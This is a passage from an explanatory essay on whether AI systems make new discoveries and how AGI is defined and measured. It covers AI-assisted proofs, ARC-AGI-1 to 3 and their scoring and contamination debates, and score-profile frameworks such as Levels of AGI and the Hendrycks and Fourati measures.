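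In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely such proofs range across mathematics. He used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. AI had found two of the proofs and people had found three, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread most widely, over the equivalent of 12 fields. In 29% of the cases where one of its steps used another, the two belonged to different fields, also the highest share among the five proofs.

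Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the sorting was automatic and relied partly on file names. A proof of 17 million lines may also use fields it does not need. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and a shortened version appeared within a week. If the shorter proofs use only a few of the 12 fields, the original combined less than the map suggests.

### Whose idea was it?

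Some of the year's mathematical results combined few ideas that people had not already combined. In early September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released results on equations of fluid flow, which they had reached with several language models. Buckmaster credited the basic idea to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked on the approach for several years, and said the models had helped push it to completion. OpenAI's announcement of its own result on the Navier–Stokes equations that month started a wider debate over how to divide credit between people and machines. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) takes that debate as its starting point.

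A harder case came from biology in September 2026, when Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. In CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

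The agents could have arrived at the system in at least three ways. They may have found it independently, which is plausible when two groups search the same kind of data. The Copenhagen work may have reached them, though Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that Claude was not trained on users' transcripts and that the company's biology team could not see them. People at Anthropic may also have pointed the agents in a promising direction. Rodríguez Mestre thought this more likely than deliberate copying, which he did not allege.

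Choosing among these explanations would require a dated record of what the agents received and what they tried, because the enzyme alone can't distinguish them. In the August transcript, for example, a reader can see that the successful route was missing from the instructions. Such a record would still leave some doubt, since a model may have absorbed an idea in training long before the record begins, just as a scientist may have taken one from a forgotten conversation. Even with the credit settled, the enzyme would be weak evidence on Patel's question, because the agents found it by searching one kind of data on a large scale, and it isn't clear that they connected separate fields.

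### Where no machine can check the answer

Patel's question now has an answer in mathematics. Language models do make new connections that lead to discoveries, at least when someone gives them a problem to work on. Alpöge supplied the decisive analogy in the Riemann proof, so it is reasonable to object to calling that discovery Claude's alone. But the analogy doesn't explain the August result or the later steps of the November one. Those later steps contain many new connections, more than the single one Patel asked for.

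His own example was a medical cure, though, and medicine has no equivalent of Lean, which made the mathematics possible. Lean does the job of Gwern's critic by rejecting false proofs, however persuasive, so a model can try thousands of bad combinations using only computing time. To test one combination for Raynaud's syndrome, doctors had to recruit 32 patients and have them swallow 12 capsules a day. Models could easily suggest a thousand such treatments overnight, but nobody could run the thousand trials. Success in medicine would depend much more on choosing well before testing, and the proofs provide little evidence about whether models can do that.

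Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Eliezer Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Williams thinks they may hardly extend beyond mathematics and code, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's view fits the mathematics well, but being testable doesn't seem to be enough. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that two models with a large budget for experiments could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one. In November, it found that models given Epoch's own research tasks tended to reuse existing ideas.

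OpenAI's October announcement also shows how much slower the process is without a machine to check the answer. The company published Lean proofs of its results in mathematics and computer science. Its third result was a mathematical construction of the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. According to Yang, human experts, including a Nobel laureate in physics, were still examining that one.

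Answering the question for medicine would require a case like Swanson's, with a model in his place. The model would propose a treatment by combining two literatures, a dated record would show that nobody had given it the idea, and researchers would then confirm in a trial that the treatment works. The enzyme falls well short of this standard because, as of early October 2026, nobody knew what it does.

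## ARC-AGI: testing whether a system can learn something unfamiliar

One way to tell a new idea from a remembered one is to check a dated record. Another is to test a system on tasks created after its training. Its score depends less on its training data and more on how well it learns. But there are endlessly many new tasks, so whoever builds the test has to choose some.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose survey of definitions Muehlhauser started from, tried to avoid the choice by including every task. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined an agent's intelligence as its performance in all the environments that a computer could simulate:

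Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit one about a millionth. The Σ adds up the weighted rewards over all environments, and the shrinking weights keep the total finite. An agent therefore scores highly by doing well in most of the simple environments and as many of the complex ones as it can.

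Nobody can compute this number. The sum has infinitely many terms, but computing K is the bigger obstacle. Showing that a program is the shortest that produces an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which ones do.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The rules of chess take thousands of bits in most languages, but might take only two in a language with a built-in command for chess. Chess would then have a weight of a quarter, and Deep Blue would look very intelligent. Switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. Theorists can often ignore that difference, but in this formula the length is an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a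 million. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids a choice of tasks but requires a choice of language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that it is entirely subjective.

### General with respect to which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that no definition of AGI can avoid such a choice. The paper treats AGI as a relation between a system, a family of tasks, the probability of meeting each task, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources. A system counts as AGI if it satisfies nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from earlier tasks and robustness to small changes.

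To prove that the label depends on the probabilities, Majumdar imagines a system that does one task well and another badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. The system counts as AGI when it is given only the task it does well, but not when it is given only the other. The proof omits the condition about transfer, which requires an improvement and not just a high score, but a suitable example would probably be easy to construct. The argument applies to anything with uneven abilities, including people. It is nearly trivial, because nobody would defend a single-task test of general intelligence. It doesn't show that two sensible choices of tasks would lead to different verdicts.

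The paper's theorem about fragility is weaker than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, arbitrarily small changes to the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. The proof adds a task that the system fails, and it works only if that task's share of the mix is larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows a 5% failure rate, for example, a system no longer qualifies when a task it always fails makes up 6% of the mix. If the task makes up 0.1%, it disqualifies only a system that was already close to the limit.

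Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest average score, over every mix of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. To be general under any choice of tasks, a system would therefore have to be good at all of them, which no person is. Anyone who calls a system AGI should say which tasks they mean and why they chose them.

### Skill that money can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any task, either by writing the necessary knowledge into the program, as Deep Blue's engineers did with chess, or by supplying so much training data that the system rarely meets anything new. Either way, its skill is weak evidence of how well it would do at a newly invented game.

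Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. If two people reach the same standard on the piano, one after a year of lessons and the other after ten, the faster learner is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet's measure resembles Muehlhauser's ratio, but it divides by knowledge and practice rather than by resources of every kind. Chollet's formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it either. As a practical substitute, he made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1.

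Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. It might fill each closed outline with yellow, or make loose blocks fall until they hit something. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Solving ARC puzzles takes only what psychologists call core knowledge, for instance that objects hold together and that a closed shape has an inside. Nearly everyone has this knowledge, so Chollet could compare solvers who start with roughly the same knowledge. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier puzzles should not help much. The puzzles require a small part of common sense but leave out other people, language and nearly everything else that the earlier tests covered.

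### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

People solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle in about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run competitions on his puzzles. Language models did poorly. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although developers had made models much larger in those years. Programs built for the puzzles did better. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve.

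In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within the organisers' $10,000 computing limit. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had shown.

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, on 24 March 2025. The grids look the same, but a solver may have to apply several rules in order or work out what a symbol stands for. The organisers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people so they could keep only those that people can solve. A typical puzzle took people about five minutes.

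A team from Nvidia won the 2025 competition with a score of 24%. Commercial models ran without the competition's hardware limits, and that December ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle. A system that the company Poetiq had built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54%, for $30 a puzzle. It used a refinement loop, in which a system drafts a solution, then repeatedly gets feedback and revises it. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls such loops the defining theme of the year.

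Twelve months later, competitors had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 4 December four teams passed the 85% mark required for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

The entries had to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four graphics processors for twelve hours. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs for a puzzle, and another process inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Frieder found no single component that explained the score.

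Much simpler systems can also solve some of the puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. It has some core knowledge built in and searches for short rules that fit the examples. Its success suggests that plain search accounts for part of any system's score.

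### The puzzles in the training data

Chollet's argument works only if a system's skill doesn't come from training on similar puzzles, and there is good evidence that models had been trained on ARC puzzles. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the version of o3 tested in December 2024 had trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. OpenAI was open about this, and the rules allowed it, because the organisers had published training puzzles for this purpose and kept the scored ones private.

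Gemini 3 Deep Think showed subtler signs of familiarity with ARC. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, and the organisers' instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle described 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in what the model had learned.

Knowing the code doesn't give a model the answers, because the scored puzzles had never been public. But a developer can still prepare a model for them indirectly, by having it invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions automatically, and then training it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles will resemble one the model has already practised. The foundation believes this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended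 it. The Nvidia team openly did something similar when it trained its winning 2025 entry on synthetic puzzles.

For this reason, the rise in scores is hard to interpret. Some of it reflects better reasoning, since base models that answer without reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The rest comes from practice that developers gave their models, and nobody outside the companies knows how large that part is.

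### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and nothing happens until they act. They can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

The games come without instructions or a stated goal. A player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Every game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

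The designers also tried to make practicing on the public games less useful. Only 25 games are public, and these are easier than the rest. The 110 private games use a wider range of mechanics, which overlap little with those in the public games.

To find out what people could do, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, for up to half an hour, and a game could go into the set if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each game, though a typical person may well get stuck on several. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

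The scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency and counts how many actions a system needs, compared with people seeing the game for the first time. For each level:

level score = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

Here a is the number of actions the system took, and h, the human baseline, is the median number taken by the people who completed the level. If an even number of people completed it, h is the larger of the two middle values. If the baseline is 20 actions and the system takes 40, the ratio is 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, and the system's score for that level is 0.5² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1%.

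The 1.15 limits what a system can gain by beating people, for instance when it finds a shortcut that the designers missed. (The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but the formula squares the cap and so allows about 132%.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the game's score is the weighted average of the level scores. It cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as people do and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. A system that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The overall result is the average over all games. The score does not depend on how long a system thinks between moves or what the thinking costs.

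### From under 1% to 99.9%

No frontier model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out, and none had by May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the test.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
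| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal's report. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November.

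GPT-6 Astra also needed less practice than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, when it could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, so Astra was compared only with successful players. The organisers had expected a machine that could finish the games to need much more exploration than a person, and they acknowledged that they were wrong.

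The replays give some idea of how Astra did it. It invented a compact notation for each game and used it to record where things were, how they interacted and the sequence of moves to make. In a separate run that let it execute code, it wrote three small programs for the maze game, to navigate, fight and predict the patrols. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the result vindicating, but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

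By Chollet's standard this is a strong result, because Astra acquired new skills from less experience than people needed. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, compared with about $13 per game for a human tester before bonuses. That cost matters to anyone who wants to use such a system, but it is a weak objection to the claim that Astra can learn, since computing tends to get cheaper.

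A better objection is that developers could have practised on games of this type, as they probably did with the puzzles. Keeping some games private is only a partial safeguard. The foundation itself had warned that a developer could train on many synthetic lookalikes, and nobody can tell from a score whether a developer did so.

### Whether a model may remember its reasoning

The foundation had decided in March not to use special harnesses for its official scores. It had tested one from Duke University that lets a model run code to search its record of past moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. People had evidently built strategies that suited some games into the harness, and the foundation did not want its scores to reflect those people's ingenuity.

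In July, OpenAI objected to the official harness deleting information during games. A reasoning model writes private notes before it acts, and the harness deleted these after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see what it had done but not the thinking behind it. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

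Chollet largely accepted the point. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that every customer can use, if the settings and costs are clearly reported. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both scores for Astra, and it plans to do the same for other models.

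The harness greatly affected Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" in the harness that preserves reasoning, but only 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, uses these figures to argue that the 99.9% was mostly due to OpenAI's software. She also points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, mixes the two harnesses.

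She is right about the comparison, but her headline goes too far. With the standard harness, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between the two models. When Sol had similar help with its memory, it reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Neither the new model nor the new harness would have come close to 100% without the other.

The 2026 competition entries also gave their models some form of memory. Frieder's system keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using a single graphics processor. The competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper. Their method gives a model a complete history of the game and lets it search that history with code. Forgetting seems to have held earlier models back at least as much as poor reasoning did.

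ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where a model has to decide for itself what to write down. This requirement is reasonable, though stricter than the one people faced. It may not distinguish people from machines for long, since Claude Fable 5.2 already scores 81.2% under those conditions.

### A threshold that was always meant to move

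OpenAI cited Astra's score when it announced that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize, which made the test, disagreed. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the test's games cover a narrow range of skills. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Real work is rarely like that, and Marcus expects such models to have a lot of trouble with open-ended tasks.

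The record mostly clears ARC Prize of moving the threshold once a machine had reached it. ARC Prize says it warned at the March launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its paper of 20 April, when the best models still scored below 1%, calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* mentioned in July that the team was already working on ARC-AGI-4, and Astra's result came in September.

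The reasons for denying that AGI has arrived did change. In April the foundation's paper cited the models' limited ability to handle new domains as a key reason they fell short of AGI. It also presented the official leaderboard as a way for the public to gauge how close models were to human-level general intelligence. After Astra the first argument is much weaker, and ARC Prize now relies on the claim that the games are too closed and too tidy, which was already true in March.

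A system that fails tasks ordinary people can do isn't as general as they are, but passing the test doesn't prove that it is, because another test might still find a difference. Chollet had suggested a way around this problem in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. This criterion makes clear what would change his mind, but it depends on how hard people look, and a search that finds nothing for a year could still succeed the year after.

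ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, may not follow this rule. According to Faisal, it targets an "invention gap" and will require new ideas, whereas the earlier versions could be solved by applying known ones. In September ARC Prize was also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves the systems it runs on. Both are worth measuring, and they come close to Patel's question about discoveries, but most adults have never made a discovery or improved an AI system. For each game in ARC-AGI-3, at least two out of ten people off the street could solve it in half an hour. If no one in a similar group can solve the new tasks in that time, a machine that fails them may still be as general as those people are.

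## Scoring a profile of human abilities

The ARC-AGI puzzles mostly measure one ability, learning something unfamiliar. A system could excel at that and still remember nothing it learned the day before. Other researchers have therefore tried to cover the whole range of human thinking by comparing machines with people on many kinds of tasks.

### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. It rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Performance has five levels above "no AI", while generality is either narrow or general.

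| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
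| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

From level 2 ("Competent") up, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. To be Competent at reading X-rays, for example, a system must match the typical radiologist, not the typical adult. A general system must meet a level's standard on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. The language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programs but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues put them at level 1.

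The scale helps explain why people misunderstand each other about AGI, since they use the term for different levels. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks the early language models were already AGI, is describing level 1. Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits level 2. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition, which is about outperforming people at most valuable work, to level 4.

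But Morris and colleagues did not provide a test to go with the scale. They did not list the tasks or decide what share of them a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. Two people could therefore agree that a system is Competent at 85% of cognitive tasks and still disagree about whether it has reached level 2.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees, and they score it from 0 to 5. AlphaGo gets a 1 because it has mastered a single game, and Waymo's driverless cars get a 2 because driving involves a group of related tasks. A system at 3 can handle several quite different kinds of thinking, one at 4 most kinds, and one at 5 all of them.

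Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are right about the grid, which puts a Go program and a driverless car in the same column. Their finer scale is less useful for language models, since ChatGPT-3.5 and the much more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get a 3. They also offer no way to measure the step from 4 to 5, which is the subject of many current arguments about AGI.

### Ten areas and a well-educated adult

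*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. The paper includes a list of abilities and two sets of scores. Its 33 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew.

They took most of their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which McGrew helped develop and which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. If people who do well on one memory test usually do well on another, the two tests probably measure the same ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with dozens of narrow ones at the bottom, a few broad ones such as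 reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and the general factor *g* at the top.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten areas worth 10 points each, so that a system with 100 points is AGI.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
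| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

On-the-spot reasoning shows how an area works. It has five parts:

- Deduction (2 points): for example, working out from a few clues who is from Shanghai and has a master's degree.
- Induction (4 points): finding the rule behind a pattern. ARC-AGI would belong in this area.
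- Theory of mind (2 points): Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. The crisps are mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know.
- Planning (1 point): fitting three cities into a 14-day trip when only some of them have direct flights between them.
- Adaptation (1 point): sorting cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback.

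GPT-5 got full marks on deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks on induction and nothing on adaptation.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but do not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different totals.

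Common sense is worth only 2 points out of 100. The sample questions ask what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete, and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4 got both points, yet in Jo's experiments it recommended walking to the car wash. The questions evidently test whether a model has everyday knowledge, but not whether it uses that knowledge unprompted. None of the ten areas specifically tests transfer between fields either, so a system could score 100 with two of the three parts of the AGI definition barely tested.

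### Amnesia, and ways around it

GPT-5's largest gap was in long-term memory storage, where it and GPT-4 both scored zero. This area covers questions that people routinely answer. A user might ask for an address they mentioned that morning or a summary of the ending of a draft novel they shared the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia.

Developers work around a model's limited memory mainly by letting it take very long inputs, so that it can reread a whole project instead of remembering it, or by letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and stop working once a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

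In August 2026 the definition's website still showed the GPT-4 and GPT-5 scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had published ten months earlier. Less direct evidence suggests that the workarounds have improved a great deal since then. For example, GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when its harness preserved its earlier reasoning.

It isn't clear whether a model with a good set of notes should get the points. Such a model could produce the address from that morning, and the test requires only the right answer. If notes earned full marks for storage, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 67. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably object, because they doubt that looking things up can replace a memory that changes with experience. They would then need a harder test, such as whether a system does its job better after a month than on its first day.

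The scoring is also capped, so it doesn't show how far models exceed people. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a later model would gain nothing by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis. A cap makes sense in a definition of human-level AI, but abilities beyond that level matter for whether superintelligence would follow.

The definition has not settled the argument even among its authors. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, notes that when Marcus disputed the claims about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, he used ten requirements from a bet.

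### Ten faculties, still without scores

In DeepMind's second attempt, Burnell and colleagues say they think earlier proposals such as this one cover too little of human thinking and compare machines with people too loosely. The second complaint seems justified, because a score of 100 means mastering everything on the list, which Hendrycks and colleagues admit is more than a college degree implies. Most graduates would probably lose points on calculus or keeping a beat.

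The DeepMind framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware, though Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately.

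Grouping abilities differently can change the total score even when the test results are the same. Hendrycks and colleagues give memory three of their ten areas, and GPT-5 got 8 of those 30 points. If they had treated memory as a single area, GPT-5 would have averaged 65% instead of 57%.

DeepMind's protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and pass an independent check.
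2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, the testers work out what percentage of the people the system outscored, and how uncertain that figure is.

This general sample sets a lower bar than the skilled adults in Levels of AGI.

The paper does not score any real system, and its three example profiles are hypothetical. Many of the necessary tests did not exist when it came out. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes to design tests for the five faculties with the biggest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes winning the prize for executive functions with a teammate. Besides new tests, the profiles require thousands of hours of human testing.

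### Ninety per cent or zero

Suppose a system scores 100% in nine areas and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average, is 90%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero, and so is its minimum. Whether the system counts as nearly AGI or nowhere close therefore depends on how its scores are combined.

With the arithmetic mean, strengths make up for weaknesses. That would be reasonable if each task needed only one ability, because a system with this profile could then do nine tasks out of ten. With the minimum, the weakest ability limits the whole score, which would be reasonable if every task needed all ten. The geometric mean falls between them. Doubling a score has the same effect in any area, so an improvement from 10% to 20% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%, but a zero in any area makes the overall score zero.

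Tasks differ in the abilities they require: running a building project takes memory of last week, but translating a letter does not. A sensible choice of scoring rule therefore depends on how many tasks need the missing ability, which nobody has measured.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single rule. All of them belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

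Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n areas, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. As p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

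| Rule | Nine areas at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 27% | 58% |
| Geometric mean, with Fourati's floor | 25% | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean, with Fourati's floor | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's average | 38% | 7% | 24% |

(Fourati's GPT-5 figures start from a total of 58%, a point higher than the one above.)

The geometric means of 25% and 16% would both be zero if Fourati didn't replace each zero with a millionth of the human level, which keeps the formula working for negative p. The size of this floor has a large effect. With a floor of 1%, the system with one missing ability would get a geometric mean of 63%, and its final score would rise from 38% to 56%. No test of memory could distinguish a millionth of human ability from a hundredth, so the exact score means little for any system with a zero.

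Fourati also points out that GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. That is weak support, since the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things. Systems have since passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't show that their abilities have become balanced.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) describes a stricter index that takes a system's worst result in each family of abilities and requires every family to pass a threshold. A single badly designed test could then keep a system from qualifying.

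Hendrycks and colleagues chose the arithmetic mean but warn against relying on it. They use almost the same example, a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage, and conclude that people should report the whole profile. This is good advice for comparing systems, but deciding whether AGI has arrived requires a rule that gives a yes or no.

Human cases leave the choice open. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison, an American, could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he still did well on intelligence tests. Few people would say that he lacked general intelligence, though he needed others to look after him. A zero for memory may be acceptable if AGI means a certain quality of thinking, but not if it means being able to do whatever a person can do. Requiring a modest minimum in every area as well as a high average would fit the second meaning better than using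 an average alone, because it would exclude a system with no memory without ruling out one with a poor memory.

### A theory of differences between people

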